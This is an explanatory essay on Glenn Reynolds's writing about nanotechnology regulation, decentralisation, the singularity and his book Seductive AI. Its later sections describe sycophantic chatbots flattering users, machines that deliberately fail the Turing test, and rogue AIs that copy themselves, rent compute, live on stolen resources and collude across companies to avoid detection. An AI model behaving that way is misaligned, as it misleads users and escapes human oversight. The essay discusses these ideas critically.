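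Reynolds relies mainly on the argument from perfection, which is less secure than he makes it sound. In a second *Ad Astra* article of 2001, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*, he conceded that dangerous uses might have the advantage at first. He argued that limits on research would lengthen this "window of vulnerability" by delaying protective technologies. But limits might delay the dangerous technologies too. A few isolated laboratories would probably advance more slowly than they could by drawing on a large open field, so even an imperfect ban could cause a useful delay. Reynolds's argument holds only if secret programs would get far on their own.

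### The military option and the Asilomar precedent

A government might instead classify the research and leave it to the armed forces. Reynolds illustrated the problem with this using a story from the early atomic age, when American law treated some information as secret from the moment anyone discovered it. A small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that it included a secret about making fissionable material. The law then denied the company's executives access to their own invention until investigators had cleared them. He also argued that secret technology is less reliable, because fewer people can look for its faults. And if the Pentagon controlled treatments for cancer and old age, it could use them to reward its political supporters.

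That left modest regulation, and his model for it was biotechnology. In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Berg began work with tumor viruses and *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Some scientists feared the work might create an infectious cancer, and Berg agreed to wait. In 1974 leading researchers called for a moratorium on the riskiest experiments. Most scientists observed it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where they worked out detailed safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into official rules for the research it funded. Many private companies followed the rules voluntarily, and the NIH relaxed them as the early fears proved exaggerated.

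Reynolds considered this the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century. He admitted one drawback: self-regulation had worked so quietly that the public hardly discussed genetically modified food until opponents seized the initiative in the late 1990s.

The precedent doesn't fit his argument perfectly. The scientists started with a moratorium, which he opposed for nanotechnology, though he allowed that a pause on particular experiments might someday make sense. The NIH also supported them, and scientists who depend on its grants have a strong reason to obey its rules.

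### His dos and don'ts

In his introduction Reynolds promised a list of "dos" and "don'ts", but he spread the advice over the last part of the article. The main measures he considered were these:

| Measure | How it would work | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Laboratories keep replicators from escaping and design them to need elements that nature does not supply | Justified, but abuse is a bigger problem than accidents |
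| Licensing | Only approved professionals handle the riskiest devices | Some benefit, though determined offenders can steal or bribe |
| Export controls | Governments keep the technology from hostile states | Harder than with nuclear equipment, which is easier to spot |
| Professional ethics | Researchers adopt shared standards and watch one another | Many advantages, but insufficient alone |
| Built-in safety | Designers encrypt a device's instructions, limit its generations and record changes | Probably effective against accidents and helpful against abuse |

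The don'ts come from his account of how strict rules backfire, which he took largely from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a law requires extremely tight limits, officials may issue hardly any. The workplace safety agency had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances in American workplaces. Strict rules for new products can also prolong the life of dangerous old ones, as when drivers keep dirtier cars because cleaner ones cost too much. And if companies must always adopt the best available technology, they have less reason to invent something better. Reynolds concluded that regulators should move in small steps. He also thought that banning research to suppress knowledge would raise First Amendment problems.

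He had already helped to draft rules of the kind he wanted. In February 1999 he joined Drexler and others at a Foresight workshop in Monterey, California, which led to the Foresight Guidelines, the main proposal for self-regulation. The guidelines state that replicators must not be able to reproduce in an uncontrolled natural environment, and they suggest insurance discounts for companies that comply. Reynolds records in the appendix to his 2001 article that Joy, the leading advocate of relinquishment, took part in a later discussion of the draft and suggested an insurance requirement.

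In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano should regulate itself before the government does, report says* (2002), Reynolds said that self-regulation is stronger than it looks: "It's the reason we comb our hair and mow the lawn." But neighbors can easily see an unmown lawn, whereas a secret nanotechnology laboratory is, by his own account, hard to see. The secrecy that defeats a ban therefore also weakens professional pressure.

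### The columns

He had been making the case to general readers since at least July 2000, when *Wait a Nano-Second…* (Reynolds and Kopel, 2000) drew on the history of biological weapons to argue against crushing nanotechnology. After the September 11 attacks, he wrote about terrorism in his TCS Daily column. In "Don't Be Afraid. Don't Be Very Afraid" (December 6, 2001), he recommended reasonable regulations, governments willing to police abuses, and a world order that discourages them, and he thought there were "at least a couple of decades" to achieve this.

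Three weeks later, in "Preventing Nanoterror Now", he asked policymakers to bring together technical experts, science-fiction writers and terrorism specialists to imagine possible attacks, and to invite ideas from the public. "A nanogram of prevention is worth a kilogram of cure," he wrote, in a passage the Foresight Institute reproduced. The titles seem to conflict, but the advice is consistent. He wanted people to prepare because they still had time.

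In a column for Fox News, he drew on the history of DNA research. Experiments in 1977 showed that bacteria could not fully "read" DNA from higher animals, which removed one source of worry. He argued that a lasting moratorium on the research would have prevented that discovery and deprived the world of better insulin, safer vaccines and the tools that identified HIV. The example is persuasive but limited, because it is a single technology whose early critics were too fearful. Opponents of nanotechnology preferred to compare it to asbestos, which proved more dangerous than most of its users had believed.

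### Objections from regulators and skeptics

The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, wanted a moratorium on making nanomaterials, the particles and other fine materials that companies were beginning to sell. Reynolds replied that there was little evidence for calling them the next asbestos. In his 2002 report, he gave them less attention than replicators because he thought their risks were more familiar. This was a gap in the report, since workers and customers would be exposed to the particles long before anyone encountered an assembler.

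Others accepted the research but wanted firmer oversight. "With greater potential for danger comes greater need for regulation," Freitas told Becker (2001). *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) proposed a worldwide regulatory system. *Overseeing the Unseeable* (Davies and Rejeski, 2007) called for a mixture of voluntary and compulsory measures. Reynolds's answer to such proposals was mostly about timing. He told Becker that old laws "often work out surprisingly well" and that laws written for a new technology tend to be pointless or disastrous. But he accepted binding safety rules for replicators, so he was closer to Davies and Rejeski than the phrase "self-regulation" suggests.

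Other critics thought there would never be anything to regulate. The best known was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, who argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. The fingers would be made of atoms, so there would not be room for all those needed to control a reaction, and an atom might stay stuck to the finger that carried it. Drexler answered that enzymes work without fingers. Reynolds's "existence proof" rests on the same point, and it shows that molecular machines can build things. But enzymes work with the limited chemistry of living cells. Assemblers were meant to go beyond that chemistry and build in materials such as diamond, and nothing in nature proves that this is possible.

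Reynolds suspected the skeptics' motives. After speaking at a meeting of the Environmental Protection Agency, he wrote that the "recent flood of 'it's impossible' claims" seemed to come mainly from a "fear of ethical or regulatory scrutiny", according to Foresight Institute's *Reynolds on EPA nanotech meeting*. He had some evidence of this motive in business. The New Atlantis reported that the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove a study of molecular manufacturing from a bill. Modzelewski, an alliance official, also sent Reynolds abusive e-mails. An industry that sells coatings and sensors has an obvious interest in avoiding talk of gray goo. But that interest doesn't affect whether Smalley was right about the chemistry, and Reynolds mostly relied on Drexler for that question.

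The technology has developed more slowly than he expected. In 2001 he wrote that research was outpacing "the most optimistic prognosticators". In a later *Examiner* column, quoted in Foresight Institute's *"Faster please" on nanotechnology*, he wrote that the field mainly produced strong materials, sensors and filters, and that the real benefits would come with molecular manufacturing. The SciTech Lawyer's *Nanotechnology* (2019) still called it an "emerging technology" with "unrealized revolutionary potential", though smaller innovations were increasing. The delay supports his advice against legislating early, because lawmakers in 2001 would have been writing rules for machines that nobody had built by 2019.

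## What has he written about the singularity and artificial intelligence?

While writing his nanotechnology columns, Reynolds also worked on *An Army of Davids*, a book in which he treated nanotechnology as one example of a larger change. It came out in March 2006, with a subtitle about ordinary people beating "Big Media, Big Government, and Other Goliaths". According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006), Reynolds covers retailing, music, film, national security and journalism, and then looks ahead to nanotechnology, longer life and the settlement of space.

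### Why small producers can compete

The argument depends on the minimum efficient scale of production, the smallest output at which a producer's cost per item is about as low as it can get. For most of history, Reynolds writes, people worked in small groups with simple tools, and a project like the pyramids took enormous effort. The Industrial Revolution then brought machines so expensive that only large organizations could make enough goods to spread the cost. Cheap computing is now lowering the efficient scale again, so one person can often do work that once required a company.

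Recorded music is one of his examples, and he has a recording studio in his basement. To use invented figures, if a professional studio costs $500,000 and each album brings in $5 after the cost of the copy, the owner must sell 100,000 albums to recover the money. If a computer and some software do the same job for $2,000, 400 sales are enough, and a musician can serve an audience too small to interest a record company. One of Reynolds's own albums spent several weeks at number one on the website MP3.com. He also ran a small record label, which he says "didn't make us rich". Beer is a similar example. He brewed his own because commercial beer bored him, and he thinks competition from home brewing made commercial beer better.

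These sums leave out the cost of finding the 400 buyers. When anyone can make an album, listeners have far more to choose from, and whoever runs the chart or the search page gains power over all musicians. Reynolds needed MP3.com to reach his listeners, much as small bloggers needed a link from Instapundit.

He did not think large institutions were finished. In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Army of Davids* quotes, he argued that the Internet does not make nation-states obsolete, because its users still live where governments can coerce them, and he gave the end of the file-sharing service Napster as an example. In January 2006 he quoted an old saying that a tiny, despised minority creates all progress, and added that the Internet had made this minority much larger. He acknowledged in Cato Unbound's *Capitalism and More* (2006) that he might "turn out to be too optimistic."

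### From home brewing to the singularity

The later chapters apply the argument to technologies that did not yet exist. In an excerpt in Foresight Institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power*, Reynolds says nanotechnology could be "the ultimate empowerer of ordinary people". If a desktop machine could build almost anything, a single household would be large enough to manufacture goods efficiently. The next chapter discusses longer lives, and the one on the singularity discusses regrown limbs and the ability to breathe underwater. Reynolds treats such changes as extensions of the pacemaker. The Week's *An Army of Davids* quotes his prediction that individuals will soon "possess powers once thought available only to nation-states, superheroes, or gods".

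This is a big step from cheap recording equipment, which existed before its price fell, whereas nobody had built an assembler. The powers of a nation-state also include making war, and a technology that gives everyone those powers gives them to murderers too. Reynolds knew this from his work on nanotechnology, where he wanted modest regulation and expected governments to police abuses. In practice, then, the individuals he saw gaining these powers would still need at least one powerful government.

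### What he took from Kurzweil, Vinge and de Grey

Reynolds took much of his picture of the future from three people he interviewed. The best known was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Reynolds reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* for *The Wall Street Journal* in 2005 and interviewed him for Instapundit that September. He adopted Kurzweil's point that people expect steady change while technology grows exponentially. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who expects it to increase by the same amount every year as it did in the first would predict only elevenfold growth.

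In the interview, which Isegoria quotes at length, Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would match human intelligence "within a quarter century", or by about 2030. Machines would then improve their own design in faster and faster cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In Foresight Institute's *Reynolds interviews Kurzweil*, he calls it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. An economics blogger at Econlib (2005), who had raised an objection to the forecasts, thought Kurzweil had answered it only "generically". The doubt about this route was reasonable. Kurzweil's date has held up better than his method, since researchers still have no such model of the brain and AI advanced mainly because they trained large networks on vast amounts of data.

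The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of the singularity, offered a version closer to Reynolds's own. Danielson (2006), in *Vernor Vinge Interviewed*, announced Vinge's podcast conversation with Reynolds that April. They discussed whether the singularity might come from the "ensemble behavior" of ordinary people with networked computers, without superhuman AI. According to P2P Foundation's *Vernor Vinge on the peer-based singularity*, Reynolds described Vinge's new novel, *Rainbows End*, as set in "pretty much an Army of Davids kind of world". Vinge's version doesn't fully match Reynolds's, because an ensemble can be superhuman while each member remains as weak as before.

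Reynolds took the idea of "escape velocity" from the biologist Aubrey de Grey. It is the point at which medicine postpones aging for middle-aged people faster than time passes. Fight Aging!'s *Genn Reynolds Interviews Aubrey De Grey* (2004) quotes a June 2004 interview for Reynolds's column in which de Grey gave a "50/50 chance" of completely curing aging within 20 to 30 years. Reynolds asked whether only the rich could afford the treatments. De Grey expected them to reach everyone within a few years, partly because rich people who lived longer would not want angry poor people to blow them up.

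Reynolds rejected the view that aging is good because it is natural. He wrote that smallpox and athlete's foot are natural too, in a passage reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Talking About the Aubrey de Grey Interview at Tech Central Station*. Fight Aging!'s *Healthy Life Extension, Taken Seriously* (2006) quotes his reply to scientists who objected that de Grey relied on technology nobody had developed. Reynolds answered that de Grey's point was that people could develop it if they tried. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think they were likely to succeed.

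Twenty years later Reynolds checked some of these forecasts. HotAir's *Is The Singularity Here?* (2026) carries a February essay in which he wrote that AI had advanced further than anyone had expected, "except possibly Kurzweil", and that space travel was moving quickly. Nanotechnology had disappointed him, and he wrote that longer lifespans "aren't in evidence". Kurzweil still thought that average lifespans would soon rise by more than a year each year. Reynolds hoped so, but noted that a rising average wouldn't guarantee him a longer life.

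### Reviews of *An Army of Davids*

Many reviewers enjoyed the book. Clarke (2006), in *Book review*, found it "brisk, yet thoroughly fascinating" and accepted its surprising conclusion that a world somewhat more like the eighteenth century than the twentieth would probably be a good thing. Collected Miscellany's *An Army of Davids by Glenn Reynolds* (2006) praised its good-natured optimism and said that it stopped short of utopia. The Washington Examiner's hostile review, *Army of One*, called it a "techno-anarchist utopia" with contempt for experts and the state. Reynolds's remarks about nation-states count against the "anarchist" part. The charge of utopianism fits the later chapters better than the early ones.

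Catholic Exchange's *Technological Messianism* credited Reynolds with making blogs a counterweight to the established media, but accused him of a naïve faith that science always moves "onward and upward". Spinuzzi (2006) complained of "simplification and glossing". He thought the book restated a known thesis that cheap communication changes organizations, borrowed examples from an earlier book on blogs, and left out scholars' criticisms of such ideas.

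Christine Rosen attacked the book's view of knowledge in *The New Republic*. Rough Type's *Rosen on Reynolds* quotes her as writing that older futurists had venerated the scientist, while Reynolds's hero is "the guy without any expertise" who sees through the elites. The book's example of "Rathergate" partly counters her criticism. In 2004 bloggers challenged documents that CBS had used in a story about George W. Bush's military service. Some of the people who joined in were amateurs as journalists but knew about typewriters and fonts, and so knew more than CBS did about the point in dispute. Cheap publishing lets such people speak, but also people who know nothing, and readers must tell them apart.

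### *The Social Media Upheaval*

By 2019 Reynolds was much less happy with the results of cheap publishing. In *The Social Media Upheaval*, another Broadside, he argued that social media had damaged politics, journalism and people's ability to think. He compared the way its users catch ideas and moods to the way inhabitants of the first cities caught one another's diseases, because they lived close together before anyone understood sanitation.

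He exempted the blogs he had praised in 2006 from this judgment because he thought they were "loosely coupled". A blogger had to find a post, read at least some of it and write something before passing it on, which gave people time to notice errors. On Twitter anyone can repeat a claim with one click, often without reading it, so a false story or a burst of anger can reach millions before anyone checks it. Bloggers also owned their blogs, while a few companies own the social networks and decide what users see. He told The Blaze in 2026 that independent media had enjoyed "kind of a golden age" from 2004 to 2008, until Facebook and its rivals drew readers into their "walled gardens". He also said that the platforms hold people's attention by pushing emotions such as fear and hatred.

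He preferred antitrust law as the remedy because he did not want officials deciding what people may say. He proposed that the government act against monopoly and collusion among the companies. This suits both his libertarian views and his dislike of Goliaths, but it would do more about the concentration of power than about the problem he diagnosed, the speed at which bad ideas spread. Five small networks would still offer one-click sharing, and they might stir up more anger than one large network does because they would be competing for attention.

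### *Seductive AI*

Reason's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robot That Passes the Turing Test* (2021) relayed a warning from Reynolds about machines that hide their abilities. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, and Reynolds advised readers to fear "the one that deliberately fails it". *Seductive AI*, his 48-page Broadside of May 2026, is about a danger that does not depend on machines hiding their abilities.

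The book begins with *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American supercomputer joins forces with a Soviet one and uses nuclear weapons to rule the world. Reynolds suggests that "cuteness, or sexiness, or simply friendliness" might be an easier way to take control. People evolved to respond to these qualities, and a machine can display them without feeling anything. Reynolds writes of the flattering chatbot, "It doesn't think at all," in a passage quoted in Folks's University Bookman review. He told The Blaze that the machines get better every year while people's ability to see through them is "a flat line". In 2006, he had expected technology to improve people as well.

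Michael Rosen, an attorney and writer, describes the book's three channels of seduction in his Washington Examiner review, *Do we want ChatGPT to seduce us?* (2026). The crudest is the sexbot. Reynolds imagines robots much more attractive than any human, and fears that their wide use would "virtually end humanity as we know it in a couple of generations". That would require a nearly complete collapse in births. In a rich country, a population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. If sexbots pushed the figure down to one everywhere, each generation would be a little under half the size of the last. Births would fall by more than three quarters after two generations, which would be a disaster but not a nearly complete collapse.

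The second channel is virtual friends and partners, sold by companies such as Replika, which Reynolds expects to become "more loyal, more attractive, more honest, more empathetic" than people. The third is general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which he calls "seductive suck-ups". In certain modes, they tell users what they want to hear and may praise even a foolish plan.

Ordinary usefulness underlies all three. "Being highly useful is the subtlest form of seduction there is," he writes, in a line quoted in Encounter Books' *Seductive AI*. People who hand a task to AI get less practice at it and need the AI more the next time, until they can hardly imagine doing anything without it. This is his most original point, and the hardest to act on because nobody has to deceive the user.

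### The evidence on flattery and companionship

Reynolds's view of flattery has the strongest research support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. A company that trains its models on user ratings may therefore make them flattering without intending to. The experiments measured attitudes after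 short exchanges, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use.

The evidence on companionship is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so heavy use may have led to loneliness, or loneliness to heavy use. The result is consistent with Reynolds's fear but doesn't show that AI companions cause people to withdraw.

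### A fiduciary duty for AI companies

Reynolds's main remedy, drawn from his own profession, is a fiduciary duty that chatbot developers would owe to their users. Such a duty binds someone in a position of trust and superior knowledge, such as a lawyer or a trustee, to act in the other person's interest. Developers would have to act in good faith, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences. If the chatbot broke the duty, the company would be liable "exactly as if" a human employee had done so.

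The comparison with an employee matters because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. A company therefore could not escape liability by showing that none of its staff had chosen the chatbot's words. Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into a hopeless business, and the chatbot praises the plan because praise keeps customers subscribing. A human financial adviser who did this to keep a client would be putting his own interest before the client's, and Reynolds's rule would treat the company as having done the same.

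Others have reached similar conclusions. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* endorses a remark by Duke law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Erickson (2026) argues that conversational AI needs a standard of care that matches its abilities and its access to private information. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would apply the duty more selectively than Reynolds, depending on how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. This seems better than a duty to every user, since asking for a soup recipe hardly creates a relationship of trust, and it would still cover a chatbot that poses as a devoted friend.

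Folks notes that courts have applied fiduciary duties broadly, and cites a Florida case in which the relationship could be "moral, social, domestic, personal". But he considers it unsettled whether Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protects chatbot companies. Reynolds could answer that the law protects a company from liability for information that someone else provides, while a chatbot composes its own replies. The defense would be stronger where a chatbot repeats another person's words.

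A March 2026 lawsuit shows another limit of the fiduciary duty Reynolds proposes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, a woman who had settled a disability claim asked a chatbot whether her lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. It agreed, then drafted motions and cited cases that did not exist. The insurance company says 74 filings followed and cost it about $300,000, and it is suing on the ground that the chatbot acted as an unlicensed attorney. Reynolds's duty might help the woman, but the insurer is the one suing, and a fiduciary owes loyalty to the client, not to the client's opponent.

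The duty also does little to prevent the dependence that comes from an AI being useful. A good lawyer leaves clients dependent on lawyers without betraying any of them, and an AI that always served its users' interests could make many more people dependent on it.

### Demons, golems and human pride

Perhaps for that reason, Reynolds also wants people to value what is distinctly human. He sees "the beginnings of such a shift" in the vandalism of technology companies' billboards and the abuse of delivery robots. Michael Rosen answers that these acts are hardly praiseworthy, and mentions a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Rosen is right, and the examples also don't show such a shift, since a person can kick a robot without valuing human company any more than before.

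Rosen also objects to Reynolds's use of folklore. Reynolds compares AI with the demons and djinn of old stories, and says the consensus of those stories is that people should refuse to deal with such creatures at all. Rosen, who has written a book on AI and Jewish tradition, replies that some of them helped people. The *maggid* was a spirit that inspired those who met it, and the golem, a man of clay, protected persecuted communities, although it usually proved dangerous. He concludes that people should shape AI into a force for good. Rosen has the stronger argument about folklore, but Reynolds's policy doesn't depend on the folklore. The fiduciary duty he proposes would be unnecessary if people refused to use AI, so the proposal already assumes that they will go on using it. A helpful golem is also an example of what Reynolds means by seduction through usefulness.

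### Grok as columnist, and AIs without owners

Reynolds uses AI himself. In August 2026 he read a claim by the commentator Larry Elder that "AI can't give writers something to say". He agreed at first, but then tested it in an essay, *In Which I Am Replaced By A Robot. Maybe*, which Welborn (2026) posted on HotAir. He gave Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, a link to his *New York Post* columns and asked what he should write about that day and what to argue.

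Grok listed three topics. It labeled the first, the conduct of "democratic socialists" in office, a "strong fit" and cited its close match to a column Reynolds had published in July. It also provided a thesis, that such politicians abandon democratic norms once elected, and a recommendation that taxpayers stop funding the institutions that support them. This was enough for a column, so Elder's claim is wrong if "something to say" means a topic and an argument. But Reynolds had asked for suggestions that followed from his archive, and Grok returned his own opinions applied to recent news, so the test cannot show whether it could have given him a new idea.

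The next month Reynolds returned to demons in *Demons in the Walls*, an essay posted by Welborn (2026) that quotes the AI researcher Joshua Achiam at length. Achiam expects "rogue" AIs to copy themselves and seek money without any owner's permission. One might rent a cloud computer and take freelance jobs online to pay its own bills. A rogue AI might also consist of several companies' models working together, so that no single company could detect it. Achiam doubts that rogue AIs would be as catastrophic as people predict, because they would have to compete for resources with AIs that serve human interests.

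Reynolds pictured such AIs living "in the cracks" on stolen computing power and paying people for whatever they needed. He admitted that the idea might be more useful to science-fiction writers than to regulators. Still, it exposes a gap in his legal remedy, because a fiduciary duty depends on there being a company to sue, and such an AI would have no company behind it.
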